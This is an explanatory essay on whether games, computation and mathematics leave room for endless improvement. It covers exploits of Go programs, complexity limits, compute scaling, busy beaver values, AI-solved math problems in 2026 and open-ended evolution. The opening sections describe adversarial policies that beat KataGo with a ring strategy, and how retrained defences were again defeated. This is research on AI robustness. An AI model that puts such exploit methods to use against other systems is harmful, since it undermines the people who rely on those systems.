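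One of the researchers, a strong Go player, also learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing online without computer help, the researcher then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. The researcher even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

Wang and colleagues connect this to exploitability, which measures how far an agent is from perfect play by its worst case instead of its usual results. It can be written as

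exploitability = B − v

where B is the best average score that any opponent could get against the agent, and v is the score that perfect play guarantees. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0. If the players take each colour equally often, v in Go is half a point per game. The adversary scored about 0.97, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. Its very high rating showed that it was better than its usual opponents, not that it was close to perfect.

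KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The updated program defended well against the original adversary, but further training brought the adversary's win rate back up to 47%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. For each defence, they trained new adversaries, which achieved these results when the defending program used 65,536 steps of search per move:

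| Defence | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| More practice on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attackers and defenders in turn | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries still used variations on the ring. People find the variations much alike and about equally easy to handle, but the programs seem to have learned particular examples rather than the general danger. The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the program trained over nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 steps of search, but in only 4% at 4,096 steps.

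### What a ceiling against perfect opponents leaves open

If chess is a draw, no amount of skill can win against a flawless player. A stronger player may still gain against a fallible one, but how much depends on the opponent's mistakes and on whether anyone can bring them about. The careful child at tic-tac-toe makes no mistakes, so a stronger player gains nothing. KataGo, by contrast, had a serious weakness that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited in years of public use.

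The many draws in correspondence chess also don't rule out a trained adversary that leads an engine into positions it badly misjudges. The Spectator describes an April 2025 game in which Stockfish rated its win as nearly certain until Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress, a defence that Stockfish could not break through. Chess engines may still be harder to exploit than Go engines, because a chess player can make many small errors and still draw, while Go normally has no draws.

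Gains from exploitation are limited too, because a player can at most win every game, and they shrink when the opponent learns. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources compared with finding it, so an attacker who wants to keep winning has to keep finding new attacks.

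## Does hard computation leave endless room for improvement?

Only perfect play would make a chess or Go program safe from every new attack, and perfect play would take more computation than anyone can perform. Although both games are finite, no player will ever exhaust them.

Exponential growth limits how much deeper a faster computer can search. If every turn offers ten moves, looking four moves ahead means judging 10⁴ = 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means judging a million. A computer that is 100 times faster can therefore search only two moves deeper in the same time. If the number of positions grew with the square of the depth instead, the same computer could search ten times as deep.

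A game can have a huge number of positions and still be easy to play perfectly. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. Three heaps of up to a million tokens allow about 10¹⁸ positions. But to play perfectly, a player only has to write the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leave an even number of 1s in every column. From heaps of 3, 5 and 7 (011, 101 and 111), taking one token from the largest heap leaves 011, 101 and 110, a losing position for the opponent. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, survey which games have shortcuts like this and which don't.

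### Why large chess boards have no shortcut

Complexity theorists study how quickly the number of steps needed to solve a problem must grow with the problem's size, whatever method is used. They usually count a method as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.

One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and adding one more city multiplies that number by 20. The problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

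Two-player games are often harder still, because a claimed win must include an answer to every move the opponent could make at every turn, which makes it slow to check. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins is EXPTIME-complete for chess on an n×n board, with one king per side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. This means that every method must take exponential time on the worst positions. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983. Unlike the case against a fast travelling-salesman method, these proofs don't rest on an unproved assumption.

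Fraenkel and Lichtenstein started from a logic game in which players take turns switching variables between true and false. Other researchers had already proved that solving this game takes exponential time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed how to turn any such game into a chess position. Each variable becomes a rook that can stand on either of two squares, and on each square it opens one channel for a queen and blocks another. White can force checkmate exactly when the first player can win the logic game. A fast way to solve chess would therefore also solve the logic game quickly, which is impossible.

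Small changes to the rules change the result. The 1981 proof leaves out the 50-move draw rule. With a version of that rule scaled to the board, chess drops to a class called PSPACE-complete, alongside Hex and Othello. Researchers believe these games also have no fast solution, but they haven't proved it. A rule against repeating any position makes chess harder than in the 1981 proof, because the players have to keep track of the whole game history. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) proves a similar result for Go if the problem includes a compact description of the positions already played. Without that description, the question is still open after more than 40 years.

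None of this proves that ordinary chess is hard. The theorems describe how the required computation grows with the size of the board, but ordinary chess has a fixed 8×8 board. In principle, one enormous table could hold the right move for every position. The theorems also concern the worst positions, which may never come up. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein thought that players "would have a hard time trying to reach" the ones they constructed. This distinction matters in Hex, where deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete, but a short argument proves that the first player can win from the empty board. And a program can play far better than any person without knowing who would win with perfect play.

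### What exponentially more computing has bought

Nobody can search chess to the end, so the practical question is how much extra computation improves play. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in five fields. Their chess data run from a beginner-level program of 1957 to the 2019 world computer championship. Their weather data are the US weather agency's errors in forecasting daily high and low temperatures. For protein folding, which means predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, they reviewed about 200 papers but could find the computing power for only five entries. Their oil data cover BP's exploratory offshore wells.

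| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil drilling | 33 | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

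In each field, equal improvements took ever larger amounts of computation. In games, the reason is the computation needed to look further ahead. In weather forecasting, part of the reason is that doubling a model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation.

These figures probably overstate hardware's contribution. Software improved over the same decades, and comparing trends can't cleanly separate the two. Thompson and colleagues argue that the link is causal, citing engineers' direct tests. Forecasters, for example, can run a model for two hours instead of one to see whether a machine twice as fast would help. But the same paper cites an estimate that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do so a few years later.

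The oil result is the hardest to take literally. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at the estimated rate would have added 228 percentage points to a success rate that can't exceed 100%. This total is possible only because Thompson and colleagues first remove an estimated decline of 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out. They also excluded three other oil companies because the data were too sparse or unreliable.

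The estimate of 5,240 for perfect chess is about 1,600 points above Stockfish's 2021 rating. At the chess rate of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, closing that gap would take about 6.6 more tenfold increases, or about 4 million times as much computing power. If computing power grew by 38% a year, as it did for chess programs, that would take 47 years. If perfect play is only about 190 points away, which is easier to believe, the same calculation gives six times as much computing power.

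People may also stop paying for more computing long before performance reaches a ceiling. The cost of the computers used for top-level chess peaked around Deep Blue's matches against Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, then fell. Thompson and colleagues warn that in fields where people still want more computing, they have been able to afford it only because it kept getting cheaper. If prices stopped falling, each tenfold increase in computing would cost ten times as much.

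### Do such costs keep smarter machines weak?

Some writers have argued that computing requirements like these would keep superhuman AI from being very powerful. Ramez Naam published a model in which a team with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2, and the difficulty of building an AI grows with the square of its intelligence. The new AI works twice as fast as the team, so in the same time it can overcome twice the difficulty and build an AI with an intelligence of 2√2, or about 2.8. That AI can build one with an intelligence of about 3.4, and the sequence approaches 4 without passing it.

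Gwern Branwen, an essayist, replies to Naam and others in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He says the general argument holds only if most important tasks are computationally hard, so that even the best agent can handle only slightly bigger cases than its rivals. Those bigger cases must also bring only slightly bigger rewards, and the rewards must not add up to much over time. He thinks each of these conditions is doubtful or false.

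One of his objections is that Naam's model holds resources fixed. If each AI in the model also has twice as much computing power as the one before, and its output rises in proportion, the sequence becomes 2, 4, 8, 16, even under the same square law. Whether an AI could keep doubling its computing power is a separate question about factories and money.

Gwern also points out that an exact answer is often unnecessary. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that navigates badly to follow.

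Complexity classes also leave out constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality, which can differ between two agents by several orders of magnitude. This reply is weaker where the computation needed grows exponentially. With ten possible moves each turn, a machine that is a thousand times faster looks only three moves further ahead. Three moves can still matter, since Ferreira measured a gain of about 66 Elo points per move. Three would add about 200 points, enough for an expected score of 76%.

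Small advantages can also decide contests, or build up. In 2016 the chess engine Komodo was rated 3,358, against Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882, a gap that gives Komodo an expected score of 94%. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern makes a similar point about delivery companies, whose profits are only a few per cent of revenue. If a company spends $97 for every $100 of sales, route planning that cuts its costs by 1% raises its profit from $3 to $3.97, or by almost a third.

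Gwern seems to be right that computational hardness doesn't make smart machines weak. Chess and Go are extremely hard by the standards of complexity theory, yet programs play them far better than people do. But his traveling salesman example also counts against endless room for improvement, because even unlimited intelligence could shorten that tour by at most 0.0474%. Finding the exact answer may take an astronomical amount of computation and bring almost no benefit. A hard problem leaves a lot to gain only if the easily computed answers are poor or a small improvement is valuable.

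Encryption is one case where quick, approximate answers are poor, because an almost correct key does not decrypt the message. Computational hardness therefore does stop a smarter attacker who has only the coded message. Gwern argues that attackers look for another way in. Leaked documents showed that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them and tapped the cables between data centres. An attacker may therefore gain a lot from greater intelligence, but mostly through methods other than better code-breaking.

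### Accuracy or length of task?

The value of a further improvement also depends on how we measure it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a rich AI developer, whose spending on computing grows exponentially, with a poor one on a fixed budget. Better chips and methods help both, so the poor developer's effective computing power also grows, only more slowly. After t years the two have bᵗC₀ and aᵗC₀, where C₀ is the starting amount and b > a > 1. If P(C) is the performance that computing power C buys, the gap between them is

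P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

If P never falls and has an upper bound, this gap shrinks to zero, because both developers approach the same limit. If P has no upper bound, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow. (This part of the result also requires P to grow fairly smoothly.)

Elo ratings that rise with log C are well above that threshold. If one developer's computing power grew tenfold each year and another's doubled, the gap between their systems' ratings would widen by 169 points a year, assuming 242 points per tenfold increase. Yet both systems would soon beat every human player nearly all the time, so the gap in their win rates against humans would vanish. In a finite game, the rating gap must eventually close too, as it did among the Hex programs that reached perfect play.

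Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code at regular intervals and wants as few errors as possible in each piece. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with reasonable reliability. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that each step fails with probability ε, and that a single failure ruins the task. The longest task with a success rate of q is then

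n ≈ −ln(q)/ε

The table works this out for a 50% success rate and compares it with accuracy on a task of ten steps.

| Errors per step | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

The engineer who checks every ten steps gains less than one percentage point from the last improvement, while the longest possible task for the other engineer becomes ten times as long. The agent is the same in both cases, so there is no single answer to whether its ability is close to a ceiling.

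Both engineers need much more computation to get these improvements. Fogelson and colleagues use a standard formula for how language models improve with scale to estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. By the same formula, cutting it to a tenth would take about 3 million times the original amount, unless methods also improve. The formula for task length is also a simplification, since an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can recover from a failed step.

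Convergence may not help the poor developer much, because the gap can widen for years before it narrows. If contracts always go to the best system, the rich developer can also keep winning them with a lead too small to matter for anything else.

### How fixed rules can keep teaching

The difficulty of computation also affects how much there is to learn. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess using only the rules and its own games. Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of information, is the length of the shortest program that can produce something, however long the program takes to run. By this measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and a short minimax program could in principle derive perfect play from them. Yet AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, and they clearly hold something useful.

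Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, resolve this by limiting the observer's computing time. For some data X, they consider every program P that can predict X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions. The length of the chosen program, called the "epiplexity" of the data, measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. The correction term measures what still looks random to that observer.

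Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The rule takes only eight bits to write down. The models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, they soon learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, they kept improving as their computing power grew.

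The results of Rule 30 were very hard to predict, and the models learned almost nothing from them. The same is true of a good random-number generator. A problem can therefore require far too much computation to solve without offering a limited learner any way to get gradually better at it.

In a further experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the row 64 steps ahead in one go needed more and more structure as their computing power increased, probably because they were learning to recognise moving patterns and the results of their collisions. Past a certain amount of computing, it became better to work through the intermediate steps, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly. These models had probably found the short rule and had enough computing power to apply it repeatedly, so they no longer needed to recognise the patterns. Finzi and colleagues consider this unusual and expect that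 more computing will normally reveal more structure in natural data. Even then, any fixed set of data contains only a finite amount of structure.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to a simulator of market crises. According to the paper, a risk model can learn from the simulated prices because it has to discover their patterns, but it may have almost nothing left to learn if it also gets the simulator's code. In chess, by contrast, AlphaZero had the rules from the start and still had a great deal to learn, because it didn't have enough computing power to work out everything that follows from them.

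## Could mathematics run out of problems?

A computer with unlimited time could work out everything that follows from the rules of chess, but it could not do the same for arithmetic, because no single method answers every question about whole numbers.

Alan Turing proved this in 1936 with the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program D that takes any program as input, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Now suppose we give D its own text. If H's answer is that D stops, D runs forever, and if H's answer is that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

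Many questions about numbers can be restated as halting problems. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. The conjecture is true if and only if that program never stops.

Kurt Gödel had already found a related limit on proof in 1931. His first incompleteness theorem covers any set of axioms that a program could list, that never leads to a contradiction, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. For any such set, some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. For axioms that prove only truths, this follows from Turing's result. If such axioms settled every question of the form "does this program stop?", we could solve the halting problem by searching through all possible proofs until we found the answer. So some programs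 run forever even though no proof from the axioms shows it.

Arithmetic has no best solver, whereas a closed world always has a best way to play. For any solver that answers some halting questions and is never wrong, Turing's construction gives us a program that we can see runs forever but that the solver can't classify. Adding that answer produces a slightly better solver, to which the same construction applies. Each improvement may be as small as one extra answer.

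### Why adding the missing axiom doesn't finish the job

We could add the unprovable statement to the axioms. A natural choice is the statement that the system is consistent, which a consistent system of this kind can't prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Starting from a system T₀, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "T₀ is consistent", let T₂ be T₁ plus "T₁ is consistent", and so on. We can then pool all of these into one system, T_ω, add the axiom that T_ω is consistent, and continue. But at every stage a program can still list the axioms, so Gödel's theorem applies again.

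Turing studied such sequences in 1939 and found that every true statement of the form "this program never stops" has a proof by the stage just after T_ω. An infinite stage can be described in many ways, however, and Turing's proof uses a different description for each statement. To know that the description is legitimate, we must already know that the statement is true, so the result does not give us a complete method for finding such truths. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used stronger axioms at each stage to reach every truth of arithmetic, but his result has the same limitation.

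The logician Torkel Franzén wrote a book about these results, *Inexhaustibility* (2004). Anyone who accepts a set of axioms as true also has reason to accept that they are consistent, which the axioms themselves cannot prove.

### The busy beaver function

In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced a function that works as a scale of difficulty for such problems. It uses Turing machines, very simple computers that move along an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. A machine has a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. This machine has two states:

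| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, stop |

If this machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s, it stops after six steps and leaves four 1s. Every other two-state machine either stops within six steps or runs forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping, so S(2) = 6.

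No single program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could settle any halting question by running the machine for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. Any computable upper limit on S(n) would also let us settle these questions, so S(n) grows faster than any function a program can compute.

People can still work out particular Busy Beaver values, and have done so despite some pessimistic predictions. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the fourth looked entirely hopeless. Allen Brady published a proof of it 20 years later, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth. In 2024 an online collaboration, most of whose members have no academic post, proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that S(5) = 47,176,870.

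The team first cut the roughly 16.7 trillion five-state machines to the 181,385,789 they needed to check. Those that stop do so within about 47 million steps, which a modern computer can easily simulate. The hard part was proving that the others never stop. The team wrote programs called "deciders", each of which recognises a pattern that guarantees a machine will run forever. The deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

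The sixth value is vastly larger. The record rose from 436 steps in 1964 to a number with 36,535 digits by 2010. Pavel Kropitz found the 2010 machine by running a search on 30 computers in a university lab, and it held the record for 12 years, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). Later records are so large that they are written as towers of powers. A tower of three tens is 10^(10^10), or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In 2022 Kropitz found a machine that runs for longer than a tower of 15 tens. A contributor called mxdys found the current lower bound in June 2025, and describing it takes three towers of tens. The first is about eight tens high. Its value is the height of the second tower, and the value of the second is the height of the third.

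These machines reach such numbers by repetition. In a comment on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Shawn Ligocki explains that the champions apply a fast-growing function, check the remainder when the result is divided by some number, and then either stop or repeat the process. The five-state champion multiplies, Kropitz's 2022 machine exponentiates, and the newest machine builds a tower of exponents at each step.

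Proving the exact sixth value requires settling every remaining six-state machine. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page listed 608 undecided machines on 30 October 2026, down from 1,064 in late July. AI systems have helped more with these than with the five-state machines. One of the undecided machines, Antihydra, starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops only if the sequence reaches a point where more than twice as many odd numbers as even numbers have appeared. If odd and even numbers keep appearing about equally often, the machine will almost certainly never stop, but nobody knows how to prove that it won't. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a similar sequence.

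### How quickly axioms run out

Machines with surprisingly few states can encode well-known questions. Most examples in this table come from Blanchard and colleagues. A user of the busy beaver wiki found the 192-state machine in November 2026 using ChatGPT, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026).

| States | The machine stops only if |
|---|---|
| 15 | A number-theory conjecture by Paul Erdős is false |
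| 25 | Goldbach's conjecture is false |
| 192 | New Foundations, an alternative set theory, contains a contradiction |
| 643 | ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, contain a contradiction |
| 744 | The Riemann hypothesis is false |

We now know that the 744-state machine never stops, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(643). Such a proof would also let us prove in ZFC that the 643-state machine runs forever, and therefore that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. S(643) is still a definite whole number, as Aaronson tells a doubtful reader in *Busy Beaver Updates*.

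The same reasoning applies to any fixed set of axioms, so only finitely many busy beaver values can be proved from it, as Aaronson points out in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. After the 2025 record, Aaronson suggested that ZFC might be unable to settle the busy beaver value for as few as 7, 8 or 9 states, rather than 20 or so.

Stronger axioms postpone the problem but don't remove it. In February 2026 a contributor built a 493-state machine whose behaviour can't be settled in ordinary set theory (ZFC), even with an added axiom about extremely large infinite sets. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence* page, this machine extends an earlier 432-state machine for ZFC alone, so covering the extra axiom took only 61 more states.

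### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

New axioms can also shorten proofs of statements that were already provable. Gödel announced this result, now known as the speed-up theorem, in 1936.

For example, take a consistent system T and the statement "no proof of this statement from T has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols", written as a claim about numbers. If such a short proof existed, we could check it and so prove from T that it exists. We could then prove both the statement and its negation from T, which is impossible because T is consistent. So there is no short proof, and the statement is true. It does have a long proof from T, which checks every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirms that none is a proof of the statement, but the universe doesn't contain enough atoms to write that proof down. If we add the axiom that T is consistent, we can prove the statement in a few pages.

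The general theorem shows that the saving has no computable limit. For any computable function f, some statement has a proof of some length L in the stronger system, while its shortest proof in the weaker one is longer than f(L). Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave another argument for this. If A is the new axiom, the stronger system has a short proof of "A or B" for any statement B. If f limited how much longer proofs could be in the weaker system, we could check whether "A or B" has a proof there by searching up to that limit. This would tell us whether B follows from the weaker system plus "A is false", but for systems that include arithmetic, no program can decide that for every B.

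So an agent may gain far more from a well-chosen axiom than from a faster computer. But the theorem provides no method for choosing one, and an axiom that is too strong might lead to a contradiction.

### Are the endless problems worth solving?

The supply of problems is endless, but most of them may be dull. Nobody needs the answer to most halting questions, and statements about their own provability rarely come up in other work. In a 1781 letter, Joseph-Louis Lagrange compared mathematics to a mine, already very deep, that mathematicians would sooner or later have to abandon unless they found new veins.

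Interesting problems might become scarcer because they tend to be short. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are at most 10¹⁰⁰⁰ statements of 500 characters. If a problem has to be that short to be interesting, the supply is finite, although nobody could ever go through it all.

But new definitions keep changing which questions count as short. The terms "elliptic curve" and "Turing machine" each replace a page of explanation with two words, so mathematicians can now briefly state questions that would once have been unreadably long. And some problems that fixed axioms can't settle are not contrived. Goodstein's theorem, a 1944 result about sequences of whole numbers, can be proved in set theory but not in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Antihydra came out of a mechanical search, but it led directly to a kind of question that mathematicians already cared about.

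### The famous problems of 2026

AI systems solved famous problems so quickly in 2026 that noticeably fewer remained. Puri (2026) reports in *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem* that in September, 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. On 6 October OpenAI released results on another 372 problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude models. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two ways of combining a grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large grids are easy to compute, but no method using only addition and multiplication can compute permanents in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power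 of the grid's size.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. At the same rate, the other 68 would last about 13 months, though they are probably harder on average.

Longer lists are much further from running out. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce its 372 results, a rate of 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The website Left to Solve catalogues 57,410 open problems. P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem were also still open in late November. Each of these four problems carries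 a million-dollar prize.

A fixed list can only get shorter, so these counts don't measure the supply of new problems. They also favour old problems, since a problem usually becomes famous by going unsolved for decades. If AI systems solve most new problems within days, few will ever become famous, however many appear. Mathematics could therefore run out of famous problems while still having others to solve.

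The new problems may still be less valuable. Preprint submissions doubled in some areas of mathematics in less than a year, but *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that the extra work is hard to value. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, by reducing a factor of log n in the running time to roughly (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that saves less than a trillionth of the running time.

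Aaronson nevertheless expects the ideas in the proofs to lead to useful work once people understand them. One of the October results shows that a quantum computer could carry out any operation on its qubits efficiently if it had the right lookup table. Most researchers had expected the opposite, and the result raises the question of whether anyone can build such a table efficiently. Methods can also spread between distant fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two of the problems, and that the two problems could hardly be further apart.

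Many solutions also leave a sharper version of the old question. Seven colours are enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. A result in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) shows that five are too few, so the minimum is now six or seven. The October release also included a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, whereas the Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. A full proof of the hypothesis followed about six weeks later. But 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) explains that the October result also covered a large family of related functions, for which the corresponding hypothesis is a separate problem.

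Some collections of problems do end. Chiou's *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem* describes how amateurs and mathematicians raced to find an example of each of 25,000 cases of one problem about the symmetries of equations, and found them all. In its account of the list of Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom curates, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports a more hopeful view, that clearing away the obscure problems could leave a core of difficult and interesting ones that shows where knowledge stops.

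### The slow climb of elliptic-curve records

Progress has been slower on the question of how complicated an elliptic curve can be. These curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians look for points on them whose coordinates are both fractions. A line through two such points usually meets the curve at a third such point, so a few points can generate many others. A curve's rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the rest, apart from a finite set of special ones.

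According to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*, the last elliptic curve record set without AI was a rank of at least 29, reached in 2024 after 18 years. In 2026 Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days. Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li then found the only known curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported in October.

The 2026 searches built on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. The record rose quickly by historical standards, but it rose by only three in a year when AI settled questions that had been open for more than a century.

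Nobody knows whether ranks have a maximum. A model that Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen, John Voight and Melanie Matchett Wood published in 2016 predicts that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21. The recent records don't contradict it, since they could be among the exceptions. If the prediction is right, there is a highest rank, and better searching can't find a higher one. But we couldn't tell from the curves alone that we had reached it, because a curve of higher rank might lie beyond the range of the search.

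## What makes a system open-ended?

An endless supply of problems can still be dull, as with long multiplication. Since the early 1990s, researchers in artificial life, a field that builds simulations and machines that behave like living things, have tried to work out what else a system needs to count as open-ended. Their usual example is the history of life, which has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years.

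*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) points out that "end" can mean a stop or a goal. A roll of the dice has no goal but soon stops, while a system stuck in a repeating cycle never stops, though nothing new will happen in it. Biological evolution seems to have neither a stopping point nor a goal. Most published definitions also mention novelty or complexity, which are about as hard to define as open-endedness itself.

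### Counting what survives

In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) tried to measure whether evolution keeps producing useful novelties. They divided a system into components, such as genotypes (versions of the genetic code) or animal families, and counted how many time steps each one had survived. If three families have existed for 10, 4 and 1 million years, the diversity is 3 and the mean activity is (10 + 4 + 1)/3 = 5. A third statistic, new activity, tracks components that have just survived long enough that luck is an unlikely explanation.

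To find out how long luck alone can keep a genotype going, they ran a "neutral shadow" of each simulation. Births and deaths happen at the same times in the shadow, but chance decides which creatures reproduce and which die. They then sorted systems into three classes:

| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows |
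| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, at some settings |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

In Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate, diversity stopped growing at every setting tested. Two catalogues of the fossil record, one of 7,111 families and the other of 3,358 marine families, showed no such limit. But diversity is "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time, forever, which no finite record can establish. There are also more fossils to study from recent periods than from older ones, which exaggerates the growth.

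Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, showed how little it takes to pass this test. In one of his toy models, parasites spread across a 256 × 256 grid of hosts. Each parasite and each host is a string of 32 bits, and a parasite does better the more of its bits match its host's. The hosts never change. Maley stopped each run when half the grid was full, and up to that point diversity kept growing and new activity stayed positive. (New activity was still below the neutral shadow's, so the pass relies on extending the trends.)

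This is a closed world, with 65,536 places and about 4.3 billion possible strings. Maley argued that life on Earth also has a ceiling, set by the number of molecules on the planet if nothing else, and is still far below it. He nevertheless called his models' success underwhelming and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than these statistics measure.

### Four conditions for endless evolution

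Statistics like these can show that a system has stalled, but not why. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) proposes four conditions that any open-ended evolving system must meet.

Individuals must pass some non-trivial test before they can reproduce, or the population may decay into trivial forms. On Earth, the test is to build and maintain a working reproductive system. New individuals must also create new ways for others to pass the test, as trees did for giraffes, because no designer could write an endless list of challenges in advance. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how to act, since anyone deciding for them would have to foresee opportunities that don't exist yet. The way the system represents individuals should not limit how large or complex they can become.

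The list does not include competition. Soros and Stanley worry that ranking individuals against each other could eliminate the ancestors of something new, because nobody can predict which discoveries will lead to others.

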